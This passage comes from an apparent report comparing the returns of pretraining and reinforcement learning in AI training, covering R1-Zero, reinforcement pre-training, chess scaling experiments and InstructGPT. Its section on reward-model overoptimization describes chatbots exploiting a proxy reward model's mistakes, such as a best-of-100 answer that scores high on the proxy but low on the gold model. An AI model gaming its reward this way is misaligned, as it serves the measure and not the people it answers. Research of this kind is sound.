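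Games and language also differ in a way that better algorithms would not change. The rules of Go determine what good play is, so a program that knows them can in principle work out everything else, whereas English is a set of conventions among people. Two untrained models rewarded for cooperating might well invent a code that worked perfectly for them, but they would have no reason to settle on English, and self-play could not teach them that the capital of France is called Paris. A system could learn such things by interacting with people rather than reading, but the information would still have to come from people.

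### RL on language models: R1-Zero and reinforcement pre-training

Despite its name, which recalls AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a large pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to this model directly, without supervised fine-tuning. The company rewarded responses for passing automatic checks and for setting out their reasoning in the required format. Long chains of reasoning developed during RL.

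"Zero" therefore refers to the missing fine-tuning stage. The base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human text, including a lot of mathematics, and could solve some of the problems before RL began. R1-Zero corresponds to the Minecraft agent pretrained on video, not the one that started at random. It is good evidence that RL can follow pretraining without an intermediate stage, but it is not evidence about the from-scratch crossover.

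Reinforcement pre-training (RPT) goes further in one respect, by using RL for the prediction task that defines pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, describes a training step as follows.

1. The model receives the beginning of a document, for example "Electric force grows with charge".
2. It writes eight separate chains of thought about what might come next, each ending in a prediction.
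3. A prediction scores 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends. Otherwise it scores 0.
4. GRPO makes the successful chains of thought more likely.

The method is attractive because any text can serve as an answer key, so RL no longer depends on a limited stock of problems with known answers. But the model still learns from human text, and the starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was already pretrained and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Dong and colleagues trained it on 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions, leaving out the tokens that were easy to predict.

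Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) raised accuracy on the hardest tokens in the test set to 23.8%, from 20.4% when the starting model predicted the next token in the ordinary way. The trained model's average accuracy was about the same as that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The starting model scored only 1.4% on the hardest tokens when it had to reason before predicting, so much of RPT's effect was to make reasoning useful for this task at all.

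Dong and colleagues fitted accuracy on these predictions to training compute C with the equation

P(C) = A/C^α + P*

It has the same shape as one term of the Chinchilla law plus a constant. Since accuracy rises with compute, A must be negative when α is positive, and P* is then the ceiling that accuracy approaches. The fit is close, but it has three free parameters and uses only six checkpoints, from 100 to 1,200 training steps. These cover a twelvefold range of compute, so the fit is weak support for any forecast about much larger runs.

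RPT also uses a great deal of compute per token of text. If each chain of thought runs to 1,000 tokens (the limit was about 8,000), generating and learning from eight of them takes around 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary pretraining on the same token. The model gets at most eight bits of information from this, one per chain, whereas ordinary pretraining shows it the right token.

The method might still be worthwhile for a strong model on difficult text, where the reasoning itself is useful to learn. After further RL on maths problems, the RPT model scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the starting model given the same further RL. A control model that had continued ordinary next-token training on the same text reached 13.0%, but its score had already fallen from 51.2% to 10.7% before the further RL. This suggests that the extra training damaged its ability to reason, and the control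 is a poor stand-in for well-run pretraining. A test that started from a base model and gave ordinary pretraining the same compute and plenty of fresh text would bear on the marginal-return crossover, but it is still missing. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with one model size, mostly mathematical text and a model that could already reason.

### The "Era of Experience" and the companies pursuing it

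David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, made the general case for learning without human data in their April 2025 essay "Era of Experience". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* summarises their prediction that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience, and that the amount of this experience will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems. These agents would keep learning for months or years instead of stopping when training ends. They would also build world models, internal simulations that predict the consequences of an action. In an interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source.

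The claim that human data limits how far a system can go is separate from the claim that a system can start without human data. AlphaGo Zero supports both claims for Go, while AlphaStar supports only the first, because RL took it far beyond what imitation had achieved but failed without imitation. If language is more like StarCraft II than Go, pretraining would still be the sensible way to begin, even if Silver and Sutton are right that experience will eventually provide most of a model's improvement.

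The one-bit argument also applies less to their proposal than to current RL, because an agent with a world model learns from everything it observes, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. That makes the from-scratch crossover more plausible, although "RL" would then include a lot of prediction, which is what pretraining consists of.

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) describes the goal as a "superlearner" that would not depend on large human datasets, with AlphaZero as the main precedent.

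The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of about $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Folha de Pernambuco describes the company as working in secrecy, and the coverage has dealt with its aims, investors and staff but not with experiments that could be compared with AlphaGo Zero's learning curve.

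In September 2026, Kahn reported that Ineffable had hired six senior people, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led RL on that project and will lead it at Ineffable. The three know from AlphaStar's ablation how badly RL can fail without human examples, so the company presumably expects better exploration or world models to make up for the lack of them. It has not publicly explained how that would work for language.

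Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They also aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it will always need updating. If they are right, a perfect simulator of the kind AlphaGo Zero had will never exist for most of what people want AI to do. Agents will then have to gather much of their experience in the real world, far more slowly than AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games in three days.

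## Controlled experiments: dividing one budget between pretraining and RL

Even if language models need pretraining, a developer still has to decide how much to do before switching to RL. Researchers study this choice by training many small models and varying the compute for each stage. Their results bear on the marginal-return crossover. Only one of the studies below, a set of chess experiments from July 2026, searched for the best division of a fixed budget. The best share for RL rose with the budget but stayed below a third. Whether it would eventually reach one half depends on how the returns to each stage change with compute, and simple algebra shows how sensitive the answer is to this.

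### Three toy models

These models are illustrative and are not fitted to data. In each one, a developer looks for the best way to split a total compute budget C = P + R between pretraining (P) and RL (R).

Suppose that performance is

a log P + b log R

The next unit of compute adds a/P if it goes to pretraining and b/R if it goes to RL, where P and R are the compute already spent on each. The best split makes these gains equal, so R/P = b/a and RL's share of the budget is b/(a + b). With a = 4 and b = 1, that share is 20% whether the budget is 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ FLOP. Pretraining and RL both have steeply diminishing returns in this model, but the best split stays the same as the budget grows, so a larger budget alone never produces a crossover.

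A better base model may also learn more from each unit of RL. An interaction term represents this:

a log P + b log R + c log P × log R, with c positive

The best ratio R/P is now (b + c log P)/(a + c log R). As budgets grow, the terms containing c dominate. Because c multiplies both logarithms, the ratio approaches one and the RL share approaches one half. The share approaches one half slowly, and never reaches it if b is smaller than a. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0.5, base-10 logarithms, and compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the best RL share is 29% when pretraining takes 10²⁰ FLOP, 34% at 10²² and 39% at 10²⁶.

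A real crossover in the best split needs something stronger, such as two sources of error that shrink at different rates. Let the remaining error be

A/P^α + B/R^β, with β smaller than α

The error that RL has to remove shrinks more slowly, so at large budgets it makes up most of what is left, and most of the money should go there. It may seem odd that the method with the slower returns gets the larger share, but the other one has little left to fix. The best split is equal when

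P = (αA/βB)^(1/(α − β))

Suppose αA/βB is 100. If the exponents differ by 0.10, pretraining and RL compute become equal at P = 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than it takes to pretrain a billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. If the exponents differ by 0.08, the two become equal at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's pretraining compute.

A forecaster would therefore need to know the exponents far more precisely than anyone does. The original Chinchilla analysis estimated the exponent for training data at about 0.28, and the corrected analysis of largely the same data estimated it at 0.366. A difference of 0.02 moves the crossover here by five orders of magnitude, and that revision is more than four times as large.

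Different rates of improvement in pretraining and RL don't necessarily make the best ratio between them drift without bound as budgets grow, though some forum commenters claim they do. In the logarithmic model, the ratio stays constant however much a and b differ. With the interaction term, it drifts toward a limit. It drifts without bound only in the power-law model, and even there the drift can be very slow. With β = 0.25 and an exponent gap of 0.10, ten times more pretraining compute raises the best ratio of RL to pretraining by only about 20%. With the same values, a developer a thousand times below the crossover should already give RL about 37% of its budget.

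Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, has reasoned that developers should spend roughly equal amounts on each stage of training. In the logarithmic model, an equal split is optimal when a equals b. It is a sensible default when the relative returns are unknown, but if a is four times b, it gives RL two and a half times its optimal share.

### RL on a fixed base model

RL's returns are easier to measure when the base model stays the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether they are predictable. Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, which in the notation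 used here is

S(R) = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (R_half/R)^k)

S₀ is the pass rate before RL, and S_max is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. R_half is the RL compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 61%, with R_half at 5,000 GPU-hours and k at 2. It scores 45.5% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 54.8% after 10,000, 59.2% after 20,000 and 60.5% after 40,000. The first doubling adds 9.3 points and the last adds 1.3.

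A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000. On a larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeated runs. These forecasts are impressive by the standards of RL, but they reach only two or three times the compute used for the fit, while pretraining laws are useful over several orders of magnitude.

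The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Runs with small batches or short limits on reasoning length did better at first but levelled off lower. A plateau in one RL run may therefore be caused by its recipe, so it is weak evidence that RL in general has reached its limit.

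Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, so a stronger pretrained model can evidently make RL much more productive. But Khatri and colleagues didn't count the compute used to pretrain either model, so their comparison doesn't show whether a developer would do better to put compute into pretraining or RL. Their equation applies to one base model and one set of training data, and they leave a law that includes pretraining compute to future work.

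Compute within RL must also be divided. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the compute for generating rollouts among the number of problems per batch, the number of rollouts per problem, and the number of training steps. In experiments on three base models, using about 120,000 GPU-hours in total, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per batch, 512 rollouts per problem remained best at large budgets, even when the researchers tried up to 2,048. The number of problems per batch mattered much less.

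Large groups of rollouts helped mostly by making success more consistent on easy problems, which the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and by producing rare successes on hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance that a group contains the mix of passes and failures that GRPO needs rises from 8% with eight rollouts to over 99% with 512.

Cheng and colleagues argue that we should expect the levelling-off when the base model and the set of problems stay fixed, just as a larger network stops helping if the training data doesn't grow. A developer who scales up RL only by running the same setup for longer will therefore underestimate what RL compute can achieve, and that error will carry over into any estimate of the marginal-return crossover.

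### The chess experiments

Shen and colleagues varied both stages. They chose chess because small models can learn to play it reasonably well, the number of possible moves is small, and a program can check every answer. Training followed the standard pipeline:

1. In pretraining, the model predicted the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, and the whole vocabulary has 81.
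2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned from 33,000 puzzles to write out several possible continuations of the game before choosing one. These written lines of play take the place of a chatbot's chain of reasoning.
3. In RL, it practised on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO. It earned a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They ran RL at four of those sizes (20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million), for 36 runs in all. They counted 10N operations for each RL token, including 2N to compare the model with a frozen reference copy.

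For each total budget, the best split was the one whose pretrained checkpoint scored highest after RL had used the remaining compute. An early checkpoint leaves more compute for RL but is a weaker starting point. At small budgets, later checkpoints did better because extra RL couldn't make up for a weak start. As the budget grew, further pretraining added less, and the best split gave RL a larger share. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

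#### The joint law

The researchers then fitted one equation to the pass@1 scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. With N for parameters, D for pretraining tokens, L for the pretraining loss and R for RL compute, it is

S = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ R_ref)

R_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first part, f(L), is the score the model would have after that much RL, and it depends only on how well the model predicts human games. The fitted function is roughly 0.03 + 130e^(−12.85L). A loss of 0.55 corresponds to a score of 14%, and a loss of 0.50 to 24%.

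The second part describes how quickly the score changes with RL compute. Each tenfold increase in R adds g to the score, and g rises with the logarithms of D and N. In the fits, ten times more pretraining tokens raised g by around 0.017, so each later tenfold increase in RL compute added about 1.7 percentage points more to the score. A tenfold increase in parameters had about half that effect.

The product of g and log R contains an interaction term like the log D × log R term in the second toy model. Pretraining raises the starting point for RL and also makes RL more productive, which moves the best split closer to even. In the chess law, unlike the toy model, pretraining's direct contribution levels off because L can't fall below the unpredictability of human play.

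Shen and colleagues used the law to score hypothetical combinations of model size, tokens and RL compute, for total budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best size, and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. Many other splits would have scored nearly as well. The upward trend is more reliable than either percentage, because the whole range of near-best RL shares rose with the budget.

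The law predicted the scores of held-out runs with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. When it was fitted to three model sizes and used to predict the fourth, the error was under 2 points for each of the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model. That case is the most like a forecast, because the model is larger than any used to fit the law.

#### Sixteen attempts instead of one

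The results change if a model gets 16 attempts at each puzzle. RL improved pass@16 for the smallest model, but for the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. More pretraining could raise pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. These results come from one set of models and one set of puzzles, and they support moving compute into RL fairly well for pass@1 but only weakly for pass@16.

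#### A check on a maths model

Shen and colleagues say that their chess numbers are not predictions for language models. To test whether the general pattern carried over to language, they pretrained a model of about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and ran fine-tuning and RL from 14 checkpoints. As in chess, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster with additional RL compute.

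This supports two parts of the law. It doesn't show that the best RL share for language models rises with the budget, because the experiment used a single model size and did not include a search for the best split.

### Why the chess law stops short of frontier budgets

Under the law, a model's test score rises linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. This can't hold indefinitely, because a score can't exceed 100%. A model that scored 60% and gained 6 points from every tenfold increase in RL compute would reach 102% after seven increases. More pretraining makes the line steeper, so the law would break down sooner for heavily pretrained models, the ones forecasters care about.

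Shen and colleagues intended the line only as an approximation to the middle of a sigmoid like the one in the ScaleRL study. On such a curve, the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute is approximately

k × ln 10 × (fraction of the possible gain already made) × (score still to be gained)

as long as the gain is small enough for the curve to look straight. Take a model that started at 20%, with a ceiling of 80% and k = 1. Halfway up, at 50%, the local slope is 0.35 per factor of ten. At 77% it is 0.07, less than a fifth as much. A straight line fitted around 50% would miss this entirely.

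Some of the chess data already showed the flattening. On the easiest puzzles, the 200-million- and 680-million-parameter models were close to their limits, and their measured slopes were small even though they had the most pretraining. The researchers therefore fitted the law to harder puzzles.

This affects the recommended split as well as the predicted score. In the equation, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds as much as the last, while pretraining's direct contribution fades. If extrapolated far enough, the equation favours RL partly because of its mathematical form. On a real curve near its ceiling, more RL would add almost nothing, and extra compute would help more in pretraining if pretraining raised the ceiling.

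There is some evidence that the ceiling on RL performance rises as pretraining loss falls. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across ten checkpoints it ranged from 12% to 47%, and checkpoints with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. Finding the ceilings of the larger models would have taken around ten times more RL compute per run. Until someone measures how ceilings change with pretraining in large language models, we can't tell from the chess results whether the best RL share keeps rising, levels off or falls.

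The experiments were also much smaller than large-scale pretraining runs. The measured RL runs used 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and the search for the best split stopped at 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took nearly 600 times that upper limit.

### Evidence from language models

Three other studies varied the pretraining of language models and then applied RL. None of them divided a fixed compute budget between the two, so they test parts of the chess result without repeating it.

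For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, and found diminishing returns in both stages. Performance levelled off once general pretraining passed about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. In RL, accuracy peaked after about 8 to 16 passes through a set of 100,000 maths problems. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, several of the 1-billion-parameter model's scores fell when pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

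In chess, by contrast, more pretraining kept helping, probably because every chess game was directly relevant to the puzzles. The web text in Qi and colleagues' first stage was only loosely related to their maths tests. Adding a second stage of 50 billion tokens, mainly of mathematical text, raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a set of grade-school problems from 6% to 21%. Without this stage, RL sometimes made the model worse than fine-tuning alone. An extra token of pretraining can therefore be nearly worthless or very valuable, depending on the text.

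Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, where they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL at many points along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the usual recommendation for a model of that size, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL applied directly to the base model did as well as fine-tuning followed by RL.

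This need not contradict the chess study, in which starting RL early was a poor use of compute, because the two studies made different comparisons. Bansal and colleagues ran RL until it stopped helping, regardless of compute, and compared the result with the same model before RL. Shen and colleagues compared RL with using the same compute for pretraining. Going from 2% to 18% is a large improvement, but pretraining might have achieved more with the same compute. Pretraining a model of this size on 4 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If each attempted solution is 500 tokens long, six million rollouts would use the same amount.

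The early results also depended on the random seed. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them. Direct RL was less effective on the harder problems of MATH. Quadrupling the parameters raised the scores but not the improvement from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining increased that improvement substantially and took far less compute.

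Another design difference probably made early RL look worse than it should. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, toward the end of a run, which improves the finished model but comes too late for a mid-run checkpoint. Qi and colleagues compared a model from a complete 40-billion-token run with a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. After identical fine-tuning, the model from the complete run solved 18.0% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9.4%. Bansal and colleagues used mid-run checkpoints, but Shen and colleagues gave their maths checkpoints a short final phase with a falling learning rate, which made them more like finished models.

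The evidence nearest to commercial practice comes from the coding company Cursor. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to code. The researchers gave the model three different amounts of further training on code, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and RL run. The versions with lower loss earned more reward after RL.

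This result agrees with the chess law's claim that pretraining loss predicts the result of RL, on a much larger model and a practical task. But it rests on three data points, and because the RL run was the same length each time, the experiment doesn't show whether the extra training on code was a better use of compute than more RL.

| Study | What varied before RL | How much RL | One budget for both stages? |
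|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Human chess games; models of 20M to 680M parameters | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues | General web text, then mathematical text; mostly 1B and 4B | Up to 32 passes through the problems | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Checkpoints from a run of 50B tokens; 1B and 4B | Until it stopped helping | No |
| Cursor | Three amounts of extra training on code; 30B | The same run each time | No |

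The studies agree that better or more relevant pretraining leads to better results after RL, as the theory of pass rates suggested.

### Does RL sharpen abilities or add them?

The best way to divide a budget also depends on whether RL can add abilities or only sharpen those the base model already has. If it only sharpens them, more RL will stop helping once the model uses them reliably. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@1 with pass@k.

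Yue and colleagues argued for the sharpening view in 2025, after finding that base models given enough attempts matched or beat the versions trained with RL. Qi and colleagues found something similar in long RL runs. After four passes through the problems, pass@16 (the share of problems solved within 16 attempts) fell, although a growing fraction of the attempts on solvable problems were correct. Before that point, however, RL raised pass@16. For one 1-billion-parameter model, pass@16 on maths problems was 36% with fine-tuning alone and 49% with RL.

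In chess, researchers can examine RL's effects more closely because they can list every legal move and the probability the model gives it. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but also made some wrong moves that the model already favoured even more likely. In one model that Shen and colleagues examined in detail, sharpening every position by the same amount accounted for only about 17% of the change that RL produced. A pass@16 score can therefore stay flat because new successes and new failures cancel out.

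When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned the model first, pass@32 rose sharply during fine-tuning and fell slightly during RL. They suggest that the model had already seen worked solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, leaving it little to learn during RL.

That may be right for their experiment, but it can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues used separate questions for fine-tuning and RL, and their pass@16 still fell when RL continued for too long. Cursor fine-tuned its model before RL too, yet the average score and the best score among several attempts both rose throughout training.

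Repeated training problems may partly explain why the results differ. Cursor never trained on the same task twice during RL, whereas the decline in *EvoLM* began after several passes through the problems. The chess models saw each puzzle about 4 to 20 times, judging by the step count and batch size. A model that trains repeatedly on the same problems can improve its score by settling on whatever worked before. No one has yet isolated this effect by comparing fresh and repeated problems at equal compute, and the studies also differ in model size, task and algorithm.

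How to divide a budget depends on how people will use the model. Someone who reads a single answer from a chatbot benefits from higher pass@1, even if the entire gain comes from sharpening. A developer who can generate many candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests cares more about pass@k. On pass@k, the larger chess models often gained more from additional pretraining than from additional RL.

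## Studies of chat quality: what RL on human preferences buys

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so pass@1 and pass@k can't measure how well it handles them. Researchers instead ask which of two answers people prefer. By that measure, a user-preference crossover had happened by 2022, when RL used less than 2% of the training compute. Developers can't extend this gain just by adding compute, because RLHF trains against a model of human preferences, and past some point more training makes the answers worse.

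### InstructGPT and GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt with a few worked examples to give GPT-3. With that kind of prompt added, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

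The test could have favoured InstructGPT in two ways, and the researchers checked both. Customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, but others who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often. The test still had a weakness, because the contractors were judging answers to other people's requests. Only 8% of the requests were classed as chat, while 46% asked the model to write something.

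The paper gives compute for the largest model in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 98.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| RL, with some pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Even 1.6% probably overstates the RL share. To keep the model from losing other skills, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining into the RL stage, using eight text examples for each of the 256,000 rollouts. If each example filled the model's 2,000-token window, this pretraining used about 50 of the stage's 60 petaflop/s-days. That would leave about 10 for RL itself, or 0.3% of the total.

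The small model also used much less compute. If it read as much text as GPT-3, its pretraining took about 27 petaflop/s-days. Its reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, whose pretraining would have taken another 125. The contractors therefore preferred a system that used roughly 4% of GPT-3's compute, even counting both models.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would, and that, at least for their customers' tasks, further work on alignment was a better investment than larger models. This claim about marginal returns is convincing for a developer who has done almost no RL, since another 60 petaflop/s-days would have extended GPT-3's pretraining by less than 2%.

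However, the preferred small model did much worse on standard tests. In the table below, every prompt included worked examples, and higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 55.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 23.9 | 33.3 |
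| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 27.7 | 36.8 |

RLHF made the models better at doing what people asked. For example, on tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The small model did not acquire the knowledge and skill that GPT-3 had gained from its far larger pretraining run.

### How much of the gain came from RL

The 85% win rate reflects supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only the fine-tuning isolates the effect of RL better, and InstructGPT won 73% of the time. On the Elo scale used for Go, a win rate of 85% is a lead of about 300 points and 73% is about 175. Fine-tuning would therefore account for roughly 125 points and RL for 175, or somewhat more than half. This split is approximate, since the same conversion puts GPT-3 with a good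 prompt slightly above the fine-tuned model, whereas the paper ranks it below.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, has given RL less credit. In an online discussion after ChatGPT's release, he argued that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT made an impact because it was designed for conversation and easy to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought RLHF had made a real but modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models. A critic replied that good dialogues are hard to produce in quantity, and that RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot says.

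The 73% win rate suggests that RL did more than Christiano allows. But the comparison doesn't settle the question, because the two stages used different amounts of human work. The reward model was trained on more than twice as many prompts as fine-tuning used, and contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each. A fairer test would compare RL with fine-tuning on better examples, written with the same amount of human effort. Christiano was also talking about ChatGPT's effect on the world, which depended on much more than contractors' preferences between answers.

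### Why more RL eventually makes answers worse

InstructGPT's reward model predicted its contractors' choices 72% of the time, about as often as two contractors agreed with each other. That makes it a good stand-in for the contractors, but a chatbot can still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To limit this, the researchers penalised the chatbot for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point. A chatbot they trained without the penalty got poor human ratings.

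Measuring this effect in detail would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

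In one of their examples, the chatbot was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. They used best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With 10 answers, the selected one was "A sponge". With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which got a far higher score than the sponge answer from the proxy but a far lower one from the gold model.

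For RL, the gain in the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its starting point. It is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the trained chatbot's answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, but the β term grows with distance and eventually outweighs the α term.

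Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. These values are only for illustration.

| Distance d | KL | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 14 | 0.63 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 (the maximum) |
| 14.8 | 218 | 0.45 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to compute. Half the optimal amount of RL therefore gives 85% of the maximum gain, twice the optimal amount gives 61%, and 2.7 times gives none. These percentages hold for any positive α and β, though the formula can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

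InstructGPT would have needed about 360 times more RL to match GPT-3's pretraining compute. Even if the actual run had stopped at a hundredth of the optimal amount, that much more RL would have taken it well past the point on this curve where the whole gain disappears. A penalty on distance could prevent this loss, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked much like stopping early, so most of the extra compute would have been wasted.

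In the RL runs, larger reward models helped by lowering β, while α stayed about the same. In the example above, lowering β by 10% raises the maximum gain by 26% and makes about 40% more RL worthwhile. With the same reward model, a 6-billion-parameter chatbot started from a higher score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but improved by less, and its score peaked at almost the same KL.

In the chess experiments, better pretraining made each unit of RL more productive. If the opposite is true for chat, a larger pretraining budget would reduce the value of RL against a given reward model. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of chatbot, which is too few to establish a trend.

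### More preference data

Developers can train a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that too much optimization still makes the answers worse. The same formula described how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the model's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline.

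Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. The average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the limit on KL, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the maximum gain depends on the data, and raising K further does not increase it. If p is 1%, the maximum gain is 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.7σ with 3 million, so ten times as much labelling raises it by about 12%.

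In their experiments, too, the returns diminished quickly. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxies, a line in ln M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot with RL, and used no human raters.

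New comparisons may be more useful if people judge the chatbot's latest answers. Gao and colleagues considered repeatedly collecting fresh preferences, retraining the reward model and continuing RL. If α and β stayed the same each time, k rounds would multiply the maximum gain by k. This is optimistic, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Aouad and colleagues' limit does not apply to this process, because their theory assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before learning anything about their quality. Either way, large amounts of RL compute are useful for chat only if developers also collect more human judgements.

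### Reasoning before a chat reply

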